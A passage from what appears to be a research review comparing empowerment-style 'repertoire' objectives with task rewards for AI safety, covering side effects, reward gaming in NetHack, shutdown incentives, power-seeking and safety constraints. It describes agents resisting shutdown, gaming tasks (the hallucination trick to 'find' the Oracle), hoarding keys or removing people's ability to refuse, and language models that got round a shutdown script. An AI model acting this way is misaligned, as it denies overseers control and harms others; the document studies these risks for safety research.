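Ji and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the agents from each seed in 128 new worlds. The agents reached 7 to 8 achievements per episode, counting both policies, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method. Some of this lead could come from extra experience. The paper's main text gives the training as a billion steps, but its list of settings gives two billion. The method also copied states to try extra skills from them, which took another 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the budget.

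The number of achievements an agent unlocks is also an imperfect guide to its empowerment. Ji and colleagues trained one variant without the part of the skill reward that makes it a valid estimate of empowerment. Those agents unlocked more than nine achievements, the most of any version. Agents trained with that part from the start unlocked far fewer. The main method adds it gradually, after the agents have explored.

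The agents also gathered materials, made tools and fought enemies. Early in training, they learned to build shelters at night out of plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues call these enclosures "houses".

There is less evidence for these behaviours than for the achievement counts. Ji and colleagues illustrate tool-making, the house and the fights with one seed each. For building, they add a selected example from each of the other four seeds, showing tiles the agent had placed. They do not report how often the agents built a house or whether the agents still did so at the end of training.

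The house also has two possible explanations. A dead agent has no influence, so shelter protects its score. But the score covered the inventory, and placing a sapling or a table changes the inventory directly, so some of the building could be a by-product of skills that use up materials. The timing, at night with enemies nearby, makes the shelter explanation more plausible, but to be sure we would need to know how often the agents built the same thing without enemies nearby.

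In their one comparison with a task reward, Ji and colleagues report that an agent rewarded with 1 for every step it stayed alive learned only survival skills, not the more complex crafting. They give this result in one sentence, without figures. If it is reliable, the agents scored on influence were gathering and building more than they needed to stay alive, as we would expect from an objective that keeps rewarding power once the agent is safe. The result is weaker evidence about other task rewards, since an agent hunting for diamonds would also have to make tools.

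These agents were also short-sighted. Their discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 14 steps away counted about half as much as an immediate one. Agents that looked further ahead might accumulate more.

### Influence has no preferred direction

Ji and colleagues scored only the inventory, which affected what the agents gathered. They left out health, hunger and thirst because influence over a quantity includes being able to set it to bad values.

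The same applies to things outside the agent's body. Ji and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When they scored all 42 measurements of the robot and the ball, the first policy took the robot to the middle of the arena and the skills spread out from there. When they scored only the ball's position, the first policy took the robot to the ball and the robot used the skills to kick it in different directions. During training, the ball entered 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares.

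In a third experiment, they gave a robot gripper three blocks in a corner and scored only the blocks' positions. The gripper moved behind the blocks, and its skills knocked them in different directions. Someone who wanted the blocks left in the corner would consider nearly all of this damage, but the objective rewarded it. It would therefore be risky to score an agent's influence over anything that can take dangerous values, such as the temperature of a hospital ward.

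The robot experiments also confirmed that fidgeting happens in practice. In one variant of the method, the classifier learned to recognise tiny movements, so the four-legged robot had a high estimated influence while hardly moving. In the main version, Ji and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's input so that only larger changes would count.

Garg and colleagues had related problems when they compared methods of estimating empowerment. One method gave almost every state the highest value it could produce, and another gave estimates with practically no upper limit. A rising empowerment score is therefore weak evidence of real influence unless researchers also measure what the agent does. Ji and colleagues did so, but their measures were of competence, such as the gripper's distance from the blocks, and would not show whether the agents did any harm.

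### What nobody measured

These results support the prediction that agents scored on breadth will gather materials and alter their surroundings. They don't show whether such agents do more damage than task-rewarded ones, because none of the studies in this section trained the same agent in the same world under each objective and counted the damage. The studies also didn't measure how much more an agent took than it needed, or whether it would let people switch it off. Other researchers have counted hazards in skill discovery with and without constraints, but they compared two versions of a repertoire objective.

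*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) warns that optimising for empowerment can encourage gaming or unsafe exploration, and recommends pairing it with measures of task success and explicit safety checks. The Crafter study measured success but had no explicit safety checks, so we have to rely on studies of other agents in other worlds for evidence about damage.

### Damage from task-rewarded agents in SafeLife

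In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) measured the side effects of agents trained on a task. They based their game on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. An agent moves through the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it.

The agent earns three points for each living cell it adds in a blue goal area, or one point for each red cell it removes. It earns an extra point for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn no points and are often so fragile that a small disturbance destroys them. The game therefore tests whether an agent will leave something alone when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

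To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the board the agent left behind with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Some patterns change at random, so they followed both boards for another 1,000 steps and compared the averages. Their measure is roughly how far living cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. It is zero if a stable pattern is untouched.

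Early in training, side effects fell by 30% to 50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents became more capable and efficient but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley give two explanations. The agents still made some mistakes that disrupted the board. More importantly, avoiding the green patterns often took extra effort without increasing the reward. In one kind of level, an agent that only had to reach the exit could go through a fragile green pattern or a yellow one that would repair itself. The green pattern was far easier to walk through, so the more efficient route was also more destructive. More training can reduce accidental damage, but it doesn't discourage damage that helps with the task.

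They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives averages over 100 levels without random patterns, with each agent playing each level ten times. Both results are shares of the maximum possible on a level.

| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Side effects on green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding cells | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| Adding cells | 1 | 42% | 21% |
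| Adding cells | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Removing cells | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| Removing cells | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| Removing cells | 2 | 53% | 10% |

A moderate penalty prevented a fair amount of damage and reduced performance modestly. But when the board contained patterns that kept growing at random, the penalty made the agent disrupt them more. In the removal task, a penalty of only 0.5 raised the disruption of these patterns from 0.09, about the level chance produces when nobody touches them, to 0.91. The agent kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state.

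Repertoire objectives could cause the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues expect that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but also encourage interference, in which an agent prevents changes it did not cause. An agent scored on its options could interfere to preserve them, much as the SafeLife agent interfered to keep the board as it was.

Nobody in the study trained a SafeLife agent for breadth. Such an agent would presumably be just as clumsy at the start. Its later behaviour would depend on whether the designer's measure of breadth included the green cells. If it did, an agent learning distinguishable skills would have a direct reason to keep changing the cells, as the robot did with the ball. The agent might leave most of them alone if the measure included only its own position.

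*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) comes a little closer, comparing, in the same game, an agent trained only on the game's reward with one that must also preserve its ability to earn a second reward. But preserving an ability is a much weaker demand than acquiring as many as possible, so this comparison would not show how an agent that seeks many abilities would behave.

### The narrow tunnel and the wide one

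In the best-known result on the other side, from *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, an empowerment bonus made an agent more cautious. The agent, a ball in a square box, had to reach a goal on the far side of a thick wall. The wall had two tunnels, and the narrower one was on the shorter route. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, plus β times its empowerment at every step, where β is a weight the researchers chose.

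Empowerment covered the next five steps, in which the ball could travel at most 2.5 units. Each tunnel was 10 units long, so from the middle the ball could reach only other parts of the same tunnel. In the narrow tunnel, it was also more likely to bump into the walls. Empowerment was therefore lower inside the tunnels than in the open. As β increased, the agent more strongly preferred the wide tunnel, although it took longer to reach the goal.

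But the narrow tunnel could not harm the agent, because hitting the wall only cut the ball's movement short. The study treats a state as safer the more control the agent has there, because an agent with many options can avoid undesirable outcomes. By that definition, a bonus for control is bound to look like a bonus for safety. The results are drawings of the paths, without failure rates, so they show that the bonus changes the agent's route but not that it reduces accidents. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes the same tunnel test and draws the same conclusion.

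The lava world is better evidence of caution because the lava could kill the agent. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also reports that a simple agent balanced exploration and safety better when it combined empowerment with a reward for gaining information. The benefit was smaller in a Dreamer agent, which had to learn its own representation of the world.

But an agent's own safety can conflict with other people's. A robot that always takes the wide corridor may be less likely to get stuck but more likely to be in people's way. The vase and box experiments of Krakovna and colleagues are more relevant to damage an agent does to other things, because their bonus for future options stopped the agent from breaking or trapping an object. They added that bonus to a task reward, so their result supports a mixed objective and is only weak evidence about training for breadth alone.

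### The pet in NetHack

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and starts with a pet that can kill them. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) found that an agent trained on the game's score killed its pet 99.4% of the time. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. An agent trained on a reward derived from a language model's preferences killed its pet only 33.4% of the time, and still achieved a higher game score. The 33.4% figure is much less certain, with a spread of about 25 percentage points either way, compared with less than one for the 99.4% figure.

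The language model's reward was based on judgements of good play, not breadth, so this result does not show that a task reward does more damage than a broader objective. Klissarov and colleagues showed the model 500,000 pairs of messages from the game and asked which message in each pair indicated better play. In their standard prompt, they told it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or going deeper into the dungeon. They then trained a reward function to predict the model's choices.

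The agent's restraint probably came from what the model had learned about good play from human text. The messages that the reward function ranked lowest included several about kicking a pet. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the prompt to favour combat, the reward began to encourage attacking the pet. A score in bits does not include any judgment of good play, so an agent scored on breadth might protect its pet because the pet was useful, or it might learn to attack it as one more distinguishable skill. We can't tell which from this experiment.

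One part of the reward did encourage variety, by dividing each message's value by the cube of the number of times it had already appeared in the episode. A count of three reduced the value to 1/27 of the original. Without this, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that it had no action for using. But this part of the reward encourages variety in what has happened to the agent, which is closer to novelty than to empowerment.

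Neither reward measured breadth, so the difference between 99.4% and 33.4% is also evidence against blaming task rewards in general for the pet's death. The game's score happened to reward killing the pet, and a different score might not have.

Klissarov and colleagues also found that combining two rewards could lead an agent to game its task. One task gave a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward alone made no meaningful progress. With the language model's reward added, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never went past the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made it hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters in the form of other characters. If the agent didn't attack the next monster and survived, that monster might eventually look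 like the Oracle, and the game would record a success.

The added reward had made the agent capable enough to find and carry out this trick. An empowerment bonus could do the same, because it also rewards an agent for surviving and becoming more capable. A designer who adds such a bonus to a badly specified task reward may therefore get more gaming, even if the bonus is well designed. The outcome can also be hard to predict. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

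## Checking how each objective treats shutdown, correction and other people

Nobody tested whether the Crafter agents would let a person switch them off, but a switched-off agent would have zero bits of empowerment, like an agent killed by lava in the block world. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) applies the same reasoning to power in general, arguing that an agent that seeks power, under nearly every definition of power, will avoid shutdown.

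A task reward gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown only while there is still reward to earn. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel that is 20 steps away. Another has 3 bits of empowerment and earns a reward of 3 for them at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents would lose the following amounts of discounted reward if they were permanently shut down.

| Situation | Task agent's loss | Repertoire agent's loss |
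|---|---|---|
| Parcel not yet delivered | 0.82 | 300 bits |
| Parcel delivered | 0 | 300 bits |
| Parcel delivered, and every further step costs the task agent 0.1 | Gains 10 | 300 bits |
| Stuck, with nothing left that either agent can affect | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different units, so we can compare only whether each agent loses, gains or is indifferent. The repertoire agent loses whenever it has at least two distinguishable futures, which is true in practically every state in an open world.

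An agent rewarded for what it can do may still have an incentive to keep a working off switch, as long as nobody else can press it. Switching itself off is one more outcome it can bring about, and going from eight reachable states to nine adds 0.17 bits to its reward. If someone else can press the switch, the agent could lose all of its bits.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about how agents treat a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed reliably tries to prevent the press, and one that prefers what will happen if it is pressed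 tries to cause the press.

If tampering cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, the repertoire agent in the table gains 0.4 × 300 = 120 bits. Once the task agent has delivered the parcel, it gains nothing from tampering, so tampering would not be worthwhile if it took any effort.

### When the difference disappears

A task agent resists shutdown almost as widely if its reward never falls below zero and never runs out. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an ideal agent that knows its environment, and showed that death is equivalent to a state that gives zero reward forever. The agent therefore avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or more, and seeks it if they are all negative. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 reverses the agent's behaviour, although such a shift normally changes nothing.

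A designer could use this on a repertoire score by subtracting, say, 2 bits at every step. In the three-exits world, the workshop would be worth 1 bit per step, the corridor −1 and shutdown 0. The agent would prefer shutdown to the corridor, but it would still resist shutdown in the workshop, where it has the most influence.

A designer can also remove the difference by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a simple case in which slightly rewarding a means as if it were an end causes severe misalignment. Suppose a designer gives the parcel robot a reward of 0.001 per step for staying active. At γ = 0.999, these rewards have a discounted total of 1, equal to the reward for delivering the parcel, and they continue after the delivery.

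Designers can instead reward an agent for stopping. *Human Control* (2023) describes utility indifference, which gives the agent a carefully tuned reward for shutdown so that the agent neither seeks nor avoids being shut down. The parcel robot would never need a shutdown reward of more than 1. A repertoire agent would need 300 bits' worth at 3 bits per step and 2,000 at 20, so the designer would have to keep estimating its influence correctly. Under this scheme, an agent also plans as if no shutdown instruction could arrive, so it would presumably have no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

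Another approach is to train the agent to be neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where a button could lengthen the game. They used a reward that trained the agents to choose evenly between the possible lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within each. Thorstad objects that neutral agents can end up with fewer coins. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100.

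The designer may want a repertoire agent to give up some of that score. But neutrality would remove only the agent's reason to prolong its operation. The agent would still gather as much influence as it could in whatever time it had.

### Whether a request to stop changes anything

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's argument is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want should take it into account. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

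*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes the argument precise for an agent that is unsure whether its plan is good for a person. Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will switch the agent off when it is bad, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 on average, so the agent gains 0.4 by leaving the switch alone. This incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in the plan, falling to 0.05 when the probability that the plan is good is 0.95.

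A repertoire agent has no such uncertainty to resolve. The number of states it can reach doesn't depend on whether anyone approves, so it would heed a warning only if the danger threatened its own options. It might stop if told that a bridge is about to collapse, but carry on if told that the bridge belongs to someone else.

However, the same is true of an agent whose task reward is a count of parcels. A task objective is safer here only if the agent treats its reward as evidence of what people want, or if people have written obedience into the task. The tests of language models that Thorstad reviews are consistent with this. When researchers interrupted a set of maths problems with a shutdown script, the most capable models usually got round it and carried on. A second team found that clear instructions about how and why to shut down ended the resistance in the models it tested. Thorstad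 reasonably treats these results as weak evidence about catastrophes, since only the maths problems were at stake.

### Whether an influential agent is harder to correct

Overseers also need to be able to change an agent that keeps running. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Empowerment runs the other way, from actions to observations. They measure both with directed information, written with an arrow:

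empowerment = I(actions → observations)

plasticity = I(observations → actions)

Directed information measures, at each step of an interaction, how much the first series so far helps predict the next item in the second, beyond what can be predicted from the second series' own past.

The definitions treat the agent and its environment alike, because each receives a history and produces the next signal. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In Abel and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, and the more Bob's play can depend on hers.

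They then prove a trade-off. Over the same stretch of about *T* steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of *T* log₂(number of possible actions) and *T* log₂(number of possible observations)

With two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit on information flow in both directions combined is about 100 bits over 100 steps. If the agent's actions carry 70 bits into what it observes, its observations can carry at most about 30 bits into its actions.

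Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a hidden coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can learn about the coin but controls nothing. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing about the coin. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something about the coin.

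The theorem says no more than this, and Abel and colleagues leave its use in designing safe agents to future work. Anything about an overseer's ability to retrain an agent is inference, and there are several reasons for caution:

- The limit applies only within one stretch of time. An agent could have great influence during the day and accept retraining every night.
- Plasticity here concerns behaviour, while retraining changes the agent's internal parameters. Abel and colleagues suggest that a similar measure could cover these, but they don't develop it.
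- The environment includes everything outside the agent. An agent could respond closely to the weather and ignore its overseer, and still have high plasticity.
- In a fully deterministic environment plasticity is zero, even for an agent that obeys every scheduled correction, because the corrections could not have been different.

The limit is also high. With Crafter's 17 actions, it is roughly 4,000 bits over 1,000 steps, and obeying an order to stop needs about one bit. The limit applies to the influence an agent actually exerts. An agent that collects passwords without using them has great potential empowerment but exerts almost no influence, so the theorem wouldn't make it any less correctable.

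Suppose an agent has two options, and an overseer unpredictably reverses its choice one time in ten. As with the unreliable two-button panel, the agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The overseer's interventions therefore lower a repertoire score even when they improve the result. They lower a task agent's reward only if they get in the way of its task.

The comparison is less one-sided for retraining. An agent that planned ahead to increase its options would favor training that added a skill and resist training that removed one. An agent whose goal was to deliver parcels would resist training that gave it a different job, but it would have no further reason to resist once it had finished its deliveries.

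### Contested and shared options

Valuing influence does not by itself require either kind of agent to harm anyone. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that everyone's power can grow at once if power means the ability to carry out one's own intentions, but that one person's gain is another's loss if it means control over others.

Suppose a robot and a caretaker work in a building with four open rooms, twelve more behind a locked door, and one key. Whoever holds the key can reach 16 rooms (4 bits), and the other can reach four (2 bits). A robot scored on the rooms it can reach scores 2 bits higher with the key, which leaves the caretaker 2 bits worse off.

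If someone props the door open, both can reach all 16 rooms. But the robot's score is no higher than when it held the key alone, so it has no reason to prefer the open door. If its score also counts whether the door is locked, holding the key gives it up to 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, so it has a reason to keep the key to itself.

Some structures naturally benefit other agents as well as their builder. Salge and colleagues point out that a second agent with a similar body could use the staircase their climbing agent built and immediately gain empowerment. The builder would lose nothing unless the two got in each other's way.

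Work on Turner's measure of power supports the same conclusion. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that power is scarce in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and a partial result that it isn't scarce when all players receive the same payoff. *Summary of the sequence* describes experiments on cases between these extremes, in which agents with unrelated goals tended to compete by default. Harris found a stronger effect when two agents were forbidden to occupy the same square, which made them compete for space. These agents had ordinary goals, so they competed even though nobody was rewarding breadth.

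### Adding other people's prospects to the objective

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent would share if its reward included how well others could do. In a small grid world, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that needed a key, and there was only one key. Each step reduced an agent's reward by 1, and the second agent lost 100 if it couldn't finish.

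The first agent learned from its own reward plus the second agent's reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient". The second followed fixed rules.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent did | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Made its box, then returned the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

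With no concern for the second agent, the task-rewarded agent saved itself one point and made the second agent lose 90. A task reward can clearly lead to serious harm when agents compete for a resource. Very little concern was enough to prevent this harm, since any coefficient above 1/90 on the second agent's points made returning the key worthwhile. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent gave up 8 points so that the second could gain 8, which left the total unchanged.

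Being considerate to one person can restrict another. In a second world, one agent hated anyone walking through its garden. When the acting agent gave that agent's interests ten times the weight of its own, it accepted a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

The addition can also give the agent a reason not to finish. In the version where others act only after the first agent has finished, that agent receives its share of their expected reward at that point. If that reward is negative, the agent can avoid it by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward and future rewards are not discounted. They also assume that the agent has a good estimate of what others might want to do, which would be hard to obtain in an open world.

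### Whether a repertoire agent would value partners

A defender of repertoire objectives might reply that an agent scored on its own options needs no caring coefficient, because other people give it options. A robot that can't open a heavy door has more options if it knows someone who can. Dmitri Gallow similarly argues that disempowering people might close off options.

The reply holds when the partner can do something the agent can't do or easily replace, when the partner needs freedom to do it, and when the agent looks far enough ahead to benefit. It weakens as the agent becomes more capable, since each new skill may make a partner unnecessary. Partners are also a risk, because they can be turned against the agent. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that give up some task reward to limit power within a team, in settings where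 adversaries occasionally take over an agent's partners and use them against it.

Measuring a partner's value in bits creates another problem. If someone will open whichever of four doors the robot asks for, they add up to 2 bits to its score. If they comply 70% of the time and otherwise open one of the other three at random, they add only about 0.64 bits, even if they have good reasons for choosing differently. The robot could gain the missing 1.36 bits equally well by earning the person's trust or by leaving them no choice.

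## Limiting a repertoire objective

If a robot's score rises when someone reliably opens doors for it, the robot has a reason to take away that person's ability to refuse. A designer might first try leaving people out of the score, which removes the direct reason to control them. But if the score still counts the rooms the robot can reach, the robot will score higher with someone who always opens doors than with someone who sometimes refuses.

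### Restricting what counts

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the inventory. A restriction like this helps in an open world because the agent earns nothing for controlling anything the designer didn't list, including things the designer never thought of.

Limiting a repertoire objective to some parts of the environment does not protect the rest. If a vase is in the way, a robot scored only on where it can put a ball is no safer than one rewarded for delivering the ball.

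Leaving variables out can also deprive the agent of useful abilities. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, taught a real four-legged robot to walk in many ways. Their method, URSA, compresses the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers and defines a skill by the average of those numbers over time. They expect that leaving out the rear leg joints would make the rear legs move in fewer ways, so the robot would cope less well when a rear leg failed. They also found it hard to predict which variables to include. A designer who removes variables for safety is therefore guessing which useful abilities the agent will lose, as well as which hazards it will avoid.

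### Ruling out unsafe states

A designer can instead keep the score broad and forbid certain states. Grillotti and colleagues gave every state a cost c(s), which is zero or less only if the state is in a safe set that they defined by hand. They then trained a network called a cost critic to predict the discounted total of future costs when the robot uses skill z:

C(s, z) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

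The robot maximises its reward while performing the requested skill, but it must keep the cost C(s, z) at or below zero. A weight between 0 and 1 enforces this limit during training. The weight rises when the critic predicts a breach, and at 1 the policy learns only to reduce the cost. Unsafe states also never enter the robot's store of skills. A similar check could keep bad procedures out of a language-model agent's library.

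After five hours of practice on the real robot, URSA had learned a varied set of gaits. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, it beat the alternatives in three of five real-world tests. But the robot also had a reward for moving forward, so this was not a pure repertoire objective. The work shows that a robot can learn many skills under a safety constraint. Grillotti and colleagues did not run URSA without the constraint, so we can't tell how many falls it prevented.

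The form of the cost matters too. In the main experiment it was 0.7 − u, where u measures how upright the robot is. If u runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly upright robot has a cost of −0.3 and a fully fallen one a cost of 0.7. Without discounting, a robot that was fully fallen 30% of the time and perfectly upright otherwise would average exactly zero and satisfy the constraint. The reward also encouraged the robot to stay up, because it earned nothing for speed unless it was upright. In a second experiment, Grillotti and colleagues never let the cost fall below zero, so time spent upright could not make up for a fall.

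It is easy to foresee that a walking robot might fall over. Listing the safe states of an office network would be much harder, and the cost critic does not detect hazards its designers left out. Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning safety boundaries from data instead.

### Showing or describing what is wanted

Showing bad behaviour is often easier than defining it. Two methods use this fact to modify METRA, an existing way of learning skills. METRA learns a map φ that gives each state a position, with neighbouring states at most one unit apart. Each skill z is a direction on this map, and the agent's reward is the distance it moves in that direction. A simulated cheetah can earn this reward by rolling as well as by running.

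Both methods multiply METRA's reward by a score f between 0 and 1, which is low for unwanted behaviour:

r = f × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) obtained f by training a network to tell whether a pair of consecutive frames came from a video of wanted or unwanted behaviour. They usually used four videos of each. With videos of running in only a few directions, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run in every direction, while METRA alone mostly taught it to roll.

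Kim and colleagues also designated one side of the world as hazardous, using videos of movement towards it as the unwanted examples. Their agent largely kept to the safe side, while METRA's agent explored both. A hand-written rule that scored the safe side 1 and the other side 0 worked even better. The video method requires existing footage of the hazard, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this footage has to come from the same environment and is often hard to get.

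Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) replaced the videos with descriptions in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*. Their method, FoG, uses a model called CLIP to compare each image of the robot with two phrases, such as one about flipping over and one about standing normally. The score f is 1 if the image is closer to the wanted phrase and α, usually 0, otherwise. For robots described by numbers instead of images, they asked ChatGPT or Claude to write the scoring rule. For the cheetah, the resulting program read the body angle from those numbers and counted anything beyond 90 degrees as a flip.

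When the simulated cheetah learned from images, METRA flipped it over in more than 70% of episodes and the video method in more than 35%. FoG had the lowest rate and still covered about as much ground. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the video method, because Kim and colleagues had given its policy exact measurements of the robot, while Yang and colleagues gave it only images. METRA needs a coloured floor to tell directions apart in images, and the video classifier learned to rely on the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture. It then accepted flips that it had not seen in training. A limit learned from examples can easily depend on a feature that merely appeared alongside the hazard.

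A stricter limit is not always safer. With α at 0, a four-legged robot still flipped in somewhat under 20% of episodes and hardly left its starting point. When Yang and colleagues raised α to 0.1, so that unwanted states earned a little reward, the robot stopped flipping altogether and travelled much further. Setting α to 0 had probably left it too little reward to learn from.

Combining limits was harder still. When Yang and colleagues trained the cheetah both to avoid flipping and to stay out of one area, it stopped flipping but did not stay out of the area. In an open world, a designer might need dozens of limits. Suppose an untrained agent meets each of 20 independent requirements 90% of the time. It then meets all of them only about 12% of the time, and with α at 0 it gets no reward the other 88% of the time.

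Multiplying by f also creates a loophole. Under METRA's own reward, an agent that runs ten units forward and comes back gains 10 and then loses 10. If f is 0 for flipping, the agent can run forward upright, gain 10, come back upside down without losing any reward, and start again. On open ground it would gain more by running on, but in a walled room the limit would reward flipping, which it was meant to prevent. Yang and colleagues don't report this, but a designer should test for it.

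### Asking people during training

Fixed rules, videos and phrases all describe hazards that someone thought of before training. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, argue that a person should instead watch the agent as it learns and respond to what it discovers. Their method, HaSD, shows the person two short recordings and asks which is better. A network learns to give each recording a total reward, R₁ or R₂, so that

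P(person prefers the first) = e<sup>R₁</sup> / (e<sup>R₁</sup> + e<sup>R₂</sup>)

If R₁ is 2 higher than R₂, for example, the network predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the first recording. The agent receives this learned reward, multiplied by a weight, on top of its reward for diverse skills.

Hussonnois and colleagues tested the method in a round room with four hazardous areas. After training, a controller with no information about the hazards used the agent's skills to reach random goals.

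| How the agent learned its skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preferences together (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Preferences cut the hazard cost by about 44% with almost no loss of success. This is good evidence that a limit can make a repertoire safer even when the agent later uses it for something else. But more than half of the hazard cost remained, and the agent with the lowest hazard cost reached far fewer goals.

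In this experiment, a formula stood in for the person. It used the hazards' locations and could supply as many answers as necessary. With only 40 answers, the skills were about as unsafe as those learned without preferences. In a separate test, the researchers themselves gave 1,400 answers in an hour and trained a model to imitate them, and the results were similar to the formula's.

A person who gives preferences only has to recognise a hazard, not predict it, but the agent must first do the hazardous thing and the person must happen to see the recording. Hussonnois and colleagues also begin training without feedback, because an agent's early behaviour gives people little to judge. This is fine in a simulation, but an agent practising on a company's network could delete something important before anyone had given feedback.

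Preferences don't necessarily limit influence either. In another room, the simulated person preferred recordings in which the agent pushed a box further, and HaSD's agents moved the box to more places than agents trained without preferences. One version of HaSD also lets the user choose the weight on preferences after training. With the weight at zero, it produced skills much like the unrestricted ones, so anyone able to change the weight could remove the limit.

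Preferences become inefficient when an agent has many kinds of skill, because a person may have to compare a run with a jump. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to label a recording with a category, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. They prove that the chance of learning something about a relevant category from one preference question shrinks in proportion to the number of categories, while the chance from one label does not. In a navigation test, agents guided by preferences began to miss some target areas when there were four, while agents guided by labels still covered sixteen well.

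These labels show whether behaviour is relevant, but not whether it is safe. The simulated cheetah learned backflips as a relevant skill, although Kim and colleagues had treated flipping as a hazard. The number of relevant categories is also fixed before training, and anything unexpected goes into the irrelevant category, whether harmless or dangerous.

People may also see fewer unexpected behaviors under this method. Recordings chosen at random were mostly irrelevant, so Hussonnois and colleagues select them so that more than half fall into relevant categories. This makes better use of people's time, but an unforeseen hazard is most likely to appear in the recordings people now see less often. The researchers measured how relevant the skills were and how useful they were for later tasks, but not how much harm they did.

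### Penalising gains in ability

A different approach is to penalise large changes in what the agent could do, without saying which changes are dangerous. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call this attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent isn't asked to pursue. For each goal *i*, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a now. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

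Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary task reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could collect 10 for each after doing nothing. If copying an administrator's password would raise both values to 15, the penalty is 10. Dividing by 20 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.34. The agent loses the same amount if smashing a machine would lower one value from 10 to 0.

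Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises only the damage. In a deterministic world, suppose the agent could reach some state in *n*′ steps if it had done nothing, and can now reach it in *n*. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty for that state is

max(0, γ<sup>n′</sup> − γ<sup>n</sup>)

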